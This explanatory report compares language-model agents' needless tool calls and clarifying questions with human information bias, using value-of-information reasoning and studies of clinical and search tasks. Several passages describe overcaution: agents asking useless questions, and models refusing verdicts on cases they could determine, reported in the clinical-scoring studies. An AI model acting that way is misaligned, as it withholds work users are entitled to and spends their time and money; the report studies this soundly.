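# Needless tool calls and clarifying questions in language-model agents: the comparison with human information bias, and training against them

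## When a question is worth asking

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it) that can also do things such as search the web, run a calculation, open a file or ask its user a question. Willison, a programmer who blogs about such systems, writes that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." At each turn of the loop, the model reads the request, its own earlier steps and whatever the tools returned. It then either gathers more information or acts, for example by giving an answer or booking a flight. In this report, a *query* is any step that gathers information, whether it goes to a tool or to a person. A clarifying question is a query to the user about what they want or what the facts are. A permission request is a question about whether the agent may take a particular action.

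Queries use money, time and attention, and agents make many that they do not need. For example, an agent asked what year the Second World War ended searches the web, reads five results and answers 1945, which it would have answered without searching. Another agent, asked to schedule a meeting on a Thursday with only one free hour, asks whether morning or afternoon would be better. People also seek information that cannot affect what they do, a tendency psychologists call information bias. In the standard experiment demonstrating it, people order a medical scan that cannot change the treatment. The two habits look alike but may have different causes, and a remedy for the habit in models depends on its cause.

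AI companies already give their models rules about when to ask questions. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added one to the standing instructions of its chat service, reprinted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). When a request leaves minor details open, Claude should make a reasonable attempt, and should ask first only if it cannot answer at all without the missing detail. If a tool could supply the detail, Claude should try the tool before asking the person, presumably because a person's attention is more valuable than a tool call. OpenAI's public guidelines for model behaviour, in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), address the opposite failure, in which the assistant acts without asking. In their example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant should work out which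 actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Both rules are sensible, but neither includes a way to tell a minor detail from one that matters.

### The value of an answer

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, measures the worth of a question by its value of information, which is the expected value of the best choice after the answer minus the expected value of the best choice now. The idea goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and to Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question or continue with the task.

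The calculation starts from the agent's probabilities for what the user might want. For each available action, the agent averages how good the outcome would be over those possibilities, and the best of these averages is the value of choosing now, $V_{\text{now}}$. Next it takes each answer $y$ that the user might give, revises the probabilities as if it had heard that answer, and finds the best action again, with value $V_y$. Weighting these by how likely each answer is gives

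$$\text{value of information} = \sum_y p(y)\,V_y - V_{\text{now}}.$$

A question is worth asking if its expected benefit is greater than the burden of asking it. In Dong and colleagues' method, the agent subtracts the burden from the benefit, asks the question with the largest positive result, and acts once no question has a positive result.

Suppose an assistant knows a traveller's habits and would by default book the morning flight to London, which is the right choice with probability 0.90. If a right booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, booking now has an expected value of 0.90. Asking one question would reveal for certain which flight the traveller wants and raise the expected value to 1, so the question is worth 0.10. If interrupting the traveller takes away 0.05, the assistant should ask. If the default were instead right with probability 0.97, the question would be worth only 0.03,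 which is less than the interruption takes away, so the assistant should book without asking.

Whether an agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. If a right booking were worth 10 instead of 1, with the cost of asking unchanged, the question would be worth 0.30 even at probability 0.97, and the assistant should ask. Dong and colleagues therefore criticize agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because such a threshold does not account for the stakes. Their tests include an animal-guessing game, where a right guess earns 1, and a medical version, where a right diagnosis earns 10.

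A question whose answer can't change the booking is worth 0, so it isn't worth asking if it takes any time or effort. It can still be informative, which makes it tempting to ask. Suppose the assistant asks whether the trip is for work. The traveller says yes with probability 2/3, and the morning flight is then right with probability 0.95. If the traveller says no, that probability is 0.80. The assistant learns something about the traveller, but it books the morning flight either way, and its average chance of being right is 0.90, the same as before it asked.

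The formula values each question on its own, but two answers that would not change the choice separately can change it together, so an agent that scores its questions singly may stop too soon. The formula also assumes an ideal chooser, for whom information never has negative value, leaving aside the expense of getting it, because the chooser can always ignore it. Language models do not reliably ignore what they read, so a needless search can make an agent's answers less accurate as well as cost money. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 500 tasks, once without web search and once with search compulsory. The model scored high for factual accuracy without searching on 150 of the tasks, and on 48 of those its score was lower with search, though some decline is to be expected in any group picked for its high first scores.

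### Useless queries and queries not worth their cost

The question about the one free hour on Thursday is a useless query because no possible answer would change the choice, so its value of information is zero. The question to the traveller whose default flight is right with probability 0.97 has some value, since the answer could change the booking, but it would do so too rarely to justify the interruption.

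A query that can't improve the result is a mistake if it takes any time or effort at all, however patient the user is. When a query helps a little, someone has to judge whether the benefit justifies the time and effort. Reasonable people will differ over whether a slightly better chance of a correct booking justifies taking ten seconds of a traveller's attention, so an agent that looks fussy to one user will look careful to another. The medical scan in the human experiment is a query of the first kind. Much of what researchers call tool overuse in models is less clear-cut, since a model that gets a sum right 99 times in 100 still gains a little from a calculator.

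The opposite failure is under-asking, which means skipping a query whose expected benefit outweighs its drawbacks. Under the values assumed above, an assistant that books the flight without asking at probability 0.90 under-asks. The same model can make both errors. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B a search tool and 817 factual questions. By their measure, it searched unnecessarily on 13.2% of the questions and failed to search when it needed to on 17.9%. Halving its searches indiscriminately would reduce the unnecessary searches but increase the missed ones, so a drop in the number of queries is poor evidence of better judgement.

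### Needless when asked, needless in hindsight

If the assistant questions a hundred travellers like the one whose default booking is right with probability 0.90, the questions cost 5 in total and correct about ten wrong bookings, for a net gain of about 5. The other ninety or so answers confirm what the assistant would have booked anyway. A reviewer who later reads the logs and knows the right answers could mark about ninety of the questions as needless, though the assistant was right to ask all hundred. A query is needless in hindsight if the choice would have been right without it. It is needless when asked if its expected gain, given what the agent could know at the time, was less than its cost.

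Many studies of models measure only the hindsight kind, because an experimenter can take the tool away, run the model again and check the answer. The studies differ a good deal in how often the model must succeed without the tool for a call to count as needless. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) labels a task "tool-unnecessary" if the model answers correctly once without the tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) run a model eight times without tools on each mathematics problem and class the problem as simple if at least half the tries succeed. Cheng and colleagues use ten tries and count the tool as necessary if even one fails. If a model solves a problem three times in four without a calculator, Zeng and colleagues would usually class a calculator call as overuse, while Cheng and colleagues would probably penalize the model for not making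 one. Neither rule includes the price of the call or the chance that the tool helps.

Wu and colleagues do include the tool's effect, scoring each task with and without the call. Their ideal policy calls the tool only where the score rises. They acknowledge that this policy is an upper bound that no agent could follow in advance, because it requires knowing both outcomes. Their figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how far out of reach the bound may be. On one set of tasks, the model scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search, while the ideal policy reached 0.94. Part of that gap is probably luck, because the model's answers vary from run to run at the setting they used, and picking the better of two varying scores raises the average even if search contributes nothing.

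Hindsight labels are still useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same tasks. *AdaVDR* (2026), a study of agents that research questions about videos, counts a call as necessary if it retrieves useful information that the model cannot recover without the call. Changing the training to favour necessary evidence raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6% to 76.2% on one benchmark.

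The hindsight label may also be partly predictable beforehand. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trained a simple classifier on six models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes before it writes its first word, to predict whether the model would fail without the tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, the classifier identified the one that did 89 to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheng and colleagues found a similarly usable signal in arithmetic and a less consistent one in factual questions, whose wording gives little clue to their difficulty. According to Wu and colleagues, it is harder to predict what the tool will contribute than whether the model needs help, because the contribution depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

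### How training rewards a query

Agents pick up much of their querying behaviour during reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually applies to the whole attempt, so if an agent searches five times and then answers correctly, training reinforces all five searches, including any that contributed nothing. An outcome-only reward depends on whether the final answer is right, not on the number of queries.

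Group-based methods judge each attempt against others at the same task. In the best-known of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage", as Zeng and colleagues set out:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Take four attempts, three right with reward 1 and one wrong with reward 0. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. A right attempt with six searches gets the same +0.58 as a right attempt with none. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing, however wasteful some of the attempts were. A query penalty, an amount that the trainer subtracts for each query, would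 separate them.

### Four explanations for needless querying

An agent may seek information for its own sake, whether or not the answer could change its choice, like the people who order the scan. Better estimates of its own knowledge would not correct this. A good test shows the agent the probabilities and the price of an answer that cannot change its choice, then checks whether it buys the answer anyway.

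Alternatively, the assistant may misjudge what it knows or what the tool will add. In the traveller example, the default booking is right with probability 0.97. If the assistant estimates that probability at 0.90, it will ask. Asking is the right choice given that estimate, but the estimate is too low. Zeng and colleagues argue that models make both kinds of misjudgement, with too little confidence in their internal knowledge (what they can answer correctly without any tool) and too much in the tool's output. The opposite errors lead to under-asking, so misjudgement can explain both asking too much and asking too little.

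A model may also query freely because its training does not penalize queries. In Zeng and colleagues' analysis, calling a tool is better when the gain in the probability of a right answer exceeds the extra cost of the call multiplied by the weight that training gives to cost. Outcome-only reward sets that weight to zero, so even a gain of one in ten thousand justifies a call. The call is then rational under the training reward, though not necessarily for the user, who pays for it and waits. This explains queries that help too little to justify their cost better than it explains useless ones. When a call adds nothing to the probability of a right answer, outcome-only reward neither teaches the model to make it nor trains the model out of the habit.

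Last, an agent may correctly judge that a query is useless and make it anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' verdicts on the results of a search tool that had stopped working. The agents called the results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but that judgment rarely led most of them to stop searching. Cheng and colleagues likewise trace most of the mismatch between needing a tool and calling it to the step between the agent's internal recognition of the need and the actual call. The behavior of such an agent is hard to distinguish from that of one that wants information for its own sake, since both keep querying when the results can't help. But an appetite for information should weaken when the source returns only irrelevant text, while a failure to stop need not.

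## People who order a test that cannot change the treatment

The best-known demonstration of information bias is a medical problem about invented diseases. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, asked people to imagine a patient whose symptoms and history suggest about an 80% chance that she has a disease called globoma. Otherwise, she has either popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing against the other two. A test called the ET scan is always positive in popitis and always negative in flapemia, but in globoma the two results are equally likely. Participants were asked whether they would do the scan if it were the only test available, and why. Many said they would, even if it were costly.

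Suppose popitis and flapemia each have a probability of 0.10. Among 100 such patients, the scan is positive in half of the 80 with globoma and in all 10 with popitis. So 40 of the 50 patients with positive scans have globoma, a probability of 0.80, the same as before the scan. The probability is also 0.80 after a negative scan, which occurs in the other 40 patients with globoma and all 10 with flapemia. The doctor treats for globoma whatever the scan shows, and 80 of the 100 patients get the right treatment with or without it. The scan's value of information is therefore zero, so it isn't worth paying for.

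This is easy to miss because the scan does provide information. A positive result rules out flapemia and raises the probability of popitis from 0.10 to 0.20. The scan perfectly distinguishes the two unlikely diseases, but the doctor won't treat either.

With different starting probabilities, the same scan becomes worth having. Let globoma have probability 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. Of 100 patients, 20 with globoma and 30 with popitis now test positive, so popitis has probability 0.60 after a positive result, and flapemia has 0.60 after a negative one. A doctor who follows the scan treats 60 patients correctly. Without it, the best she can do is treat everyone for globoma, which is right for 40. The scan is therefore worth 0.20. More generally, if globoma has probability $g$ and the other two diseases share the rest equally, the scan can change the treatment only if $g$ is below 1/2.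 For $g$ between 1/3 and 1/2 it is worth

$$(1-g) - g = 1 - 2g.$$

The scan is equally accurate in all these cases, so nobody can tell from its accuracy alone whether to order it.

The calculation also assumes that all three diseases are equally bad to miss. If untreated popitis did five times as much harm as either of the others, the doctor would still treat for globoma without a scan, but after a positive result she would switch to popitis, since 0.20 × 5 is more than 0.80. The problem includes no such difference, so a participant who wanted the scan for this reason would have had to invent it.

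### Waiting for news that makes no difference

*The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) describes an experiment in which the decision is about a holiday instead of a treatment. Students imagined that they had just taken an important exam and could buy a very cheap trip to Hawaii, on an offer that expired the next day. They could buy the trip, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for one more day (*Decision Making & Reasoning*, Sacramento State course notes). Most students would buy the trip if they knew they had passed, and most would also buy it if they knew they had failed. But when they did not yet know the result, most preferred to wait for it before deciding.

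This breaks what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle: if you would choose something whether or not an event has happened, you should choose it without knowing. Tversky and Shafir suggest that people break the rule when they have a different reason for the same choice in each case. The trip is a reward after a pass and a consolation after a fail, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason and is reluctant to think through both cases.

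Ziano and colleagues replicated the finding in 2021, according to FORRT's entry on *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* in an atlas of replications. In the problem about paying to know, the effect of not knowing was 0.30 on a scale of association from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 in the original study. The effect in a companion problem about gambling did not replicate.

Paying $5 for useless information is a small loss. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, found a larger one, which comes from how people use the answer once they have it. In one problem, students decided whether to register for a course in their own subject that would not run again before they graduated. One group learned at the outset that the usual, excellent professor was on leave and a less popular one would teach, and 82% of them registered. In a separate group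 who expected the excellent professor, everyone registered. So the choice of professor made no difference to the decision for about four students in five. Yet when another group heard that the excellent professor might be on leave, and that they could wait a day to find out, 56% waited.

Those who waited then learned that the less popular professor would teach, which put them in the same position as the first group. Nearly half of them turned the course down. Overall, 29% of those given the option of waiting turned it down, compared with 18% of those who knew from the start.

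The change was greater in a problem about a half-price CD player. Among students who knew that they also owed $90 for repairs to an amplifier, 91% bought the player. When the repair might cost $90 or nothing, 69% waited a day to find out. They learned that it would cost $90 and mostly decided against the player, so only 55% of the whole group bought it. Bastardi and Shafir think that people ask because the information looks relevant, and then infer from having asked that it must matter. Two variations support this. In one, the reason given for waiting was that the shops had already closed for the day. About as many people waited, but roughly three-quarters of them then bought the player despite the bill. In the other, the repair would cost either $90 or $180. If people had waited in the original problem because a $90 bill would rule out the purchase, they would have had no reason to wait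 here, since either bill would rule it out. No more than about 30% should then have waited, but 92% did.

The answer can push the choice in either direction. Students playing a loan officer all considered the same applicant, who had an unpaid debt of $5,000. Of those who had waited to learn whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000, 72% approved the loan. Of those who had waited to learn whether it was $5,000 or $1,000, 29% approved it.

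Most of these choices were hypothetical, but the pattern also appeared with real money. Bastardi and Shafir had 133 students play a game in which another player divides $10 and the student can accept the division or veto it, which leaves both with nothing. One group saw at the start that the other player had offered them $2 and kept $8, and 80% of them accepted. The rest of the students could give up the veto at once or wait to see whether the offer was $2 or $5. Anyone who would accept $2 would presumably accept $5, so at most a fifth of them should have needed to wait, but 43% did. More than four in five of those who waited then vetoed the $2. In all, 35% of this group got nothing, compared with 20% of the first group. A Princeton University article on Shafir's research describes a hypothetical choice with much higher stakes. In that study, 65% of dialysis nurses were willing to give a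 kidney to a relative if they had first decided to take a compatibility test, compared with 44% if they knew from the start that they were suitable.

Waiting was free or nearly free in most of these problems, so the harm came mainly from the students changing their choices after they waited. A needless search can also make a language model's answers worse, though perhaps for a different reason. The students seem to have read meaning into their own decision to ask, while a model may just have more bad text in its context.

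### Paying to be sure before choosing

In the holiday problem, a student might wrongly expect to choose differently after a pass and after a fail. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, tried to rule out that mistake by making the right choice as obvious as they could. They hid $20 in one of two boxes, A or B. A coin flip selected one of two urns, and a ball drawn from that urn determined the box. In one version, the first urn held 100 balls marked A, and the second held 60 marked A and 40 marked B. Box A was therefore the better choice whichever urn the coin picked, and the instructions stressed that A always had more than a 50% chance of holding the money. Before choosing, participants could pay 50 cents to learn which urn it was. Someone who picks box A wins with probability 0.80 on average, whether or not they pay.

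Separate groups received this offer at different points:

| When the offer came | How many paid 50 cents |
|---|---|
| Before choosing a box | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Before choosing, but after saying which box they would pick for each urn | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| After choosing a box, before learning whether they had won | 1 of 21 (5%) |

All 23 people in the first group then chose box A. In the second group, everyone who paid at these odds had just said that they would pick A for either urn, so they knew, or could easily have seen, that the answer would not change their choice. One participant wrote afterwards that the fee had bought "a sense of security, no matter how false or unnecessary".

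Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people value confidence at the moment of choosing. In their model, a person who is about to choose with a probability $\theta$ of winning gets a satisfaction of

$$\theta + v(\theta),$$

where the first term is the ordinary value of the gamble, with the prize counted as 1, and $v$ is the pleasure of feeling confident. They assume that $v$ rises faster the closer $\theta$ comes to certainty. Take $v(\theta) = \theta^2$ as an example. Without the information the person chooses at 0.80, for a total of 0.80 + 0.64 = 1.44. With it, the person chooses half the time at 1 and half the time at 0.60. Those are worth 2 and 0.96, which average 1.48. The chance of winning hasn't moved, but the person is better off by 0.04, which is 80 cents if we measure it against the $20 prize. This person would pay the 50 cents and refuse to pay $2.

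The model also predicts that people will care most about ruling out the worst case. In a version with three urns, participants could buy the answer to one question. When the gap between the urns was widest and the fee was 50 cents, 18 of 32 people bought an answer. Of those 18, 13 asked whether the ball came from the worst urn and only 3 asked about the best one, although the two answers were equally informative by the usual measure, the variance of the resulting probabilities.

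These groups are small, so the fall from 78% to 52% could be chance. Thinking through both cases made a significant difference, at the usual 5% level, in only one of the fourteen versions that allow the comparison. The fall to one in 21 is far too large to be chance. If the smaller fall is also real, the human bias has more than one source. Some people pay because they haven't worked out what they would do with the answer, and others pay even though they have.

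### Whether it is a mistake

Curiosity alone does not seem to explain why people paid for information in the box experiment. *The demand for and avoidance of information* treats curiosity as a basic desire to fill gaps in one's knowledge, and lists the experiment among the cases where people give up something of value to satisfy it. But people who were merely curious about the urn should have been nearly as curious after choosing a box, when they still did not know whether they would win the prize, and almost nobody paid then. Curiosity could still play some part if people attend to an unanswered question only while they have a choice to make. Eliaz and Schotter propose a similar explanation under another name.

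Information that is useless for one choice may help with a later one. Bastardi and Shafir give the example of someone who will go fishing whether or not it rains, but wants to know about the rain when deciding whether to take a coat. The same is true of the ET scan. If the treatment for globoma fails, the doctor has to choose between the other two treatments, and the scan would tell her which disease the patient has. A participant who thought ahead had a sensible reason to value it. But the doctor could wait and scan only the 20 patients in 100 whose first treatment fails, unless the delay would be dangerous or the scan would no longer be available. The box experiment avoids this problem because participants had nothing left to decide after they chose a box.

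Reassurance is harder to dismiss as a reason for ordering such a test. Someone who pays 50 cents to feel sure, and enjoys the feeling, has got what they paid for. Eliaz and Schotter therefore treat the demand for confidence as a preference that decision theory should accommodate. That seems reasonable when the person who pays is also the one reassured. It seems less reasonable when a doctor orders a scan for her own peace of mind, because the patient bears the cost. An agent that searched the web only to become more confident would likewise be spending its user's money.

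Another objection is that people usually assume that what they hear in a conversation is relevant. If an experimenter mentions a scan or a repair bill, a participant may reasonably suppose that it has some use. Bastardi and Shafir tested this with a version of the CD problem that mentioned the uncertain bill and then revealed it before anyone could choose. In that version 75% bought the player, compared with 91% of those who knew about the bill from the start and 55% of those who could wait to find out. So mentioning the uncertainty may explain almost half of the drop, and the decision to wait seems to explain the rest. This result helps explain why the answer swayed people, but it doesn't show why they wanted it.

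Eliaz and Schotter reply that people who trusted the experimenter to offer only useful things should also have bought the information after choosing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who has already chosen can see at once that the urn no longer matters, while someone who has yet to choose may suspect a catch. Stronger evidence against the trust explanation is that more participants paid when the better urn held more A balls. With 51 A balls in the worse urn and a fee of 50 cents, 48% paid when the better urn held 60 A balls, 65% when it held 80 and 74% when it held 100. A vague feeling that the offer must be useful would not obviously produce that pattern.

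Psychologists have also been too quick to call a question worthless. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, re-examined a well-known task in which people must decide between two diseases, A and B. Participants learn how common one symptom is in disease A and may ask for one more figure. The textbook answer is to ask how common the same symptom is in disease B, because only the pair of figures shows which disease the symptom favours. Most people instead ask about a second symptom in disease A, which researchers had taken as strong evidence of irrationality. Crupi and colleagues show that, in the standard versions of the task, people's choices largely match the search that gives the best chance of picking the right disease. If a symptom turns out to be very common in disease A, that favours A somewhat, even if we can only guess roughly how common it is in B.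 They add that this doesn't show that people are generally good at judging evidence. The ET scan problem is less open to this kind of criticism because participants are told how the scan turns out in every disease, so they have little to guess.

### What reduces it

Fewer people paid for an answer that could not change their choice as its price rose. With 100 and 60 A balls in the two urns, the share who paid fell from 78% at 50 cents to 43% at $2 and 35% at $4, which was a fifth of the prize.

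Having people consider what they would do after each possible answer also helps, though the evidence is mixed on how much. Tversky and Shafir report that people choose consistently once they are aware of what they would prefer under each outcome. In the box experiment, about half still paid after doing this. Bastardi and Shafir gave 34 people both versions of the CD problem, one after the other, so that the comparison was obvious. Only one of them bought the player in the first version and then turned it down in the second, but 56% still chose to wait for the repair bill. Seeing both versions almost stopped people from misusing the answer but did much less to stop them from wanting it.

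Other researchers have changed how they present the evidence. People are more likely to consider alternatives to a favoured diagnosis if they see how probable a finding is under each diagnosis, or if the question names both possibilities. Baron and colleagues, among others, used the second method. Telling people how well a test's results separate one disease from another can therefore improve their judgement of evidence, but it does less to stop them ordering a useless test. Participants in the ET scan problem already had the figures for all three diseases, and many still wanted the scan. They needed to work out whether either result would change the treatment.

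Practice seems to do little to correct this mistake. Eliaz and Schotter gave 24 people the same choice 20 times. Half never bought the information, and the other half kept buying it at much the same rate, with 40 purchases in the first five rounds and 34 in the last five. People may find it even harder to learn outside the laboratory. Bastardi and Shafir point out that people who ask for useless information go on to use it, so they tend not to notice the mistake. A student who waits to hear about the professor, and then drops the course, will think the wait was worthwhile.

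## Medical questions put to language models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, adapted the ET scan experiment for language models. They tested 20 models for 30 human biases, using managers' decisions instead of medical ones. In one scenario, a manager at a drug company has seen the results of a mid-stage trial and must decide whether to start the final stage. In the information-bias test, the model reads about a decision and a proposed course of action. In one version the researchers ask how confident it is about going ahead, and in the other they ask whether it needs more information first. The model sees only one version at a time and answers on a seven-point scale. The researchers count it as information bias when the model reports high confidence in the first version and a strong need for information in the second.

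Scores run from −1 to 1, and random answers score about zero. The models averaged 0.54 for information bias, the highest average of the 30 biases. The next three averaged 0.41. Every model scored above zero, from 0.29 for the small Llama 3.2 3B to 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two of the larger Llama models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

A more serious problem than the design's age is that the drug manager has no figures for working out whether more information could change the decision, whereas participants in the ET scan problem can work out that the treatment will stay the same. A report of side effects might well stop the trial, so even someone fairly confident about going ahead would be right to want one, just as the traveller's assistant was right to ask while 90% sure of the booking. The information in the test is also free,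 so a model loses nothing by saying that it needs more. A high score may therefore reflect reasonable doubt. A better test would use cases in which the missing information demonstrably can't change the decision.

### Cases that no missing fact can change

Doctors' scoring systems provide such cases. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

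Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, call a case determinable if no missing fact could change the conclusion. To check this, they work out the lowest total the patient could have, $S_{\min}$, and the highest, $S_{\max}$. If $\theta$ is the threshold, the case is determinable when

$$S_{\min} \ge \theta \quad\text{or}\quad S_{\max} < \theta.$$

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so those two facts are enough to put her at high risk, whatever her blood pressure, diabetes status and history of stroke. Three of the five facts are known about another patient: he has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes. His risk is still unclear, because without his age and history of stroke, his total could be anything from 1 to 4.

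If the only aim is to classify the patient, any further question about a determinable case is a useless query. A question about an undeterminable case may not be worth asking either, for example if only a very unlikely value of a missing fact would change the conclusion.

Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of single patients and asked whether each patient met a criterion, did not meet it, or could not be classified from the information given. They tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly beforehand. The models made almost no mistakes when the descriptions were complete. With a plain prompt and incomplete descriptions, they were right on 80 to 100% of the cases that could still be classified, but on only 11 to 64% of those that could not. The more common error was to give a verdict without enough information,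 though some models also declined to give one when they had enough.

The physician on the team examined 125 wrong answers in which the models had shown their working. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a plausible value for a missing fact and treated it as known. In another 18, it had withheld a verdict or assumed the worst because a fact was missing.

Instructions to be careful didn't reliably help. Watanabe and colleagues told the models to say they could not determine the answer when they were uncertain. Compared with asking only for step-by-step reasoning, this raised accuracy on undeterminable cases in six of the eight models but lowered accuracy on determinable cases in four. Llama 4 Maverick went from 73% to 86% on undeterminable cases and from 81% to 62% on determinable ones. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that fewer premature verdicts inevitably mean more unnecessary refusals.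 That seems too strong, because Gemini 3 Pro improved from 50% to 67% on undeterminable cases and still got every determinable case right.

### Going by how much is known

The researchers made these incomplete cases by removing facts one after another from complete ones, so the determinable cases also tended to contain more facts. A model could do fairly well just by judging how much it had been told. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, separates determinability from the amount of information. The model sees two patient descriptions of about equal length, with the same number of missing facts, and must pick the determinable one. Watanabe and colleagues then add one relevant fact to one of the descriptions without changing which case is determinable. A model that checked whether the missing facts could matter would therefore have no reason to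 change its choice.

All five models tended to favour the case with the extra fact. The table gives their error rates on 120 pairs with reasoning switched on, meaning that the model works through the problem in text before answering. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Model | No fact added | Fact added to the determinable case | Fact added to the open case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
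| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.0% | 10.8% | 29.2% |

Watanabe and colleagues call this factor coverage bias, the tendency to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it. They measure it as the error rate when the open case gains the fact minus the error rate when the determinable case gains it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference is 19 percentage points with reasoning and 17 without. Reasoning cut this model's errors on the original pairs from 42.5% to 12.5% but did not reduce the bias. For GPT-5.5, reasoning reduced the difference from 29 points to 3. The remaining difference is six errors against two, too few to tell whether any bias remains, so stronger models may be largely free of it.

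When Watanabe and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about a drug allergy, the models without reasoning became less likely to pick that case as determinable, so longer text doesn't explain the result. Reasoning removed most of this decrease.

Like people who order the ET scan, the models don't reliably check whether the missing information could change the conclusion. The human mistake leads only to more tests, but factor coverage bias could lead a model to ask either too many questions or too few. A model with this bias would ask useless questions about the 80-year-old with heart failure, whose few known facts already determine the conclusion, and might stop too soon with a patient it knows a lot about.

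The models compared two finished descriptions and could not ask for more, so the bias fits better with a misjudgement of the information they already had than with a preference for information for its own sake. Watanabe and colleagues have not tested whether the bias also appears when a model questions a patient one fact at a time. They also deliberately left out instructions on how to check a case. In their earlier study, worked examples of the procedure had improved accuracy, much as thinking through both urns may have helped some people in the box experiment.

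### Stopping too early and too late

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested when models choose to answer as evidence comes in. They took 1,050 published medical cases and revealed the findings one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for the next or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. It was told to answer as soon as the evidence ruled out the other nine. Three other models independently marked that point, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases on which all three agreed. The average case had about 26 findings, and the evidence became sufficient at about the 21st. Feng and colleagues call any mismatch between that point and when the model chooses to answer "evidence-value misalignment".

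They ran nine open models from Chinese developers. The table shows five of them, with percentages rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Too early | On time | Late | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 46% | 9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 27% | 11% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17% | 44% | 8% | 31% |

Six of the nine models answered too early more often than they answered late or not at all. The other three, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models, more often answered late or not at all. Some answers were only slightly early or late, but even when answers up to two findings early or late are counted as on time, Qwen3-8B still answers too early in 96% of cases.

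A doctor who is 95% sure may be right to stop before the evidence rules out every alternative, but in this test waiting carried no penalty, and the early answers were often wrong. Feng and colleagues reran the cases that models had answered early and blocked any diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. Kimi-K2.6, for example, had answered 178 cases too early and got 45.5% of them right, compared with 77.0% when it had to wait. By the definition used here, most of the models' early answers look like under-asking.

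The models that kept waiting look more like people with information bias. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason they waited, because in the cases still running when the evidence became sufficient, the nine models gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. But much of the waiting seems to come from the format of the test. In the original set-up, each model saw a full record of its earlier decisions to wait. In a check on 200 cases, Feng and colleagues showed models all the evidence but only their last two decisions. The share of cases that DeepSeek-V4-Flash never answered fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. For Claude Opus 4.8, which they added for this part of the work, it fell from 56% to 36%, and then to 12.5% when they also changed the reply format and how the program tracked the case.

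A tendency to seek more information would not explain those drops, because the same evidence was still to come in every version. A long run of decisions to wait apparently makes another one more likely. Fixing this doesn't by itself produce good judgement, though. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained only four points of accuracy from the shorter record, so most of the answers it added were wrong. Accuracy for Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 37.5% to 75% after both changes.

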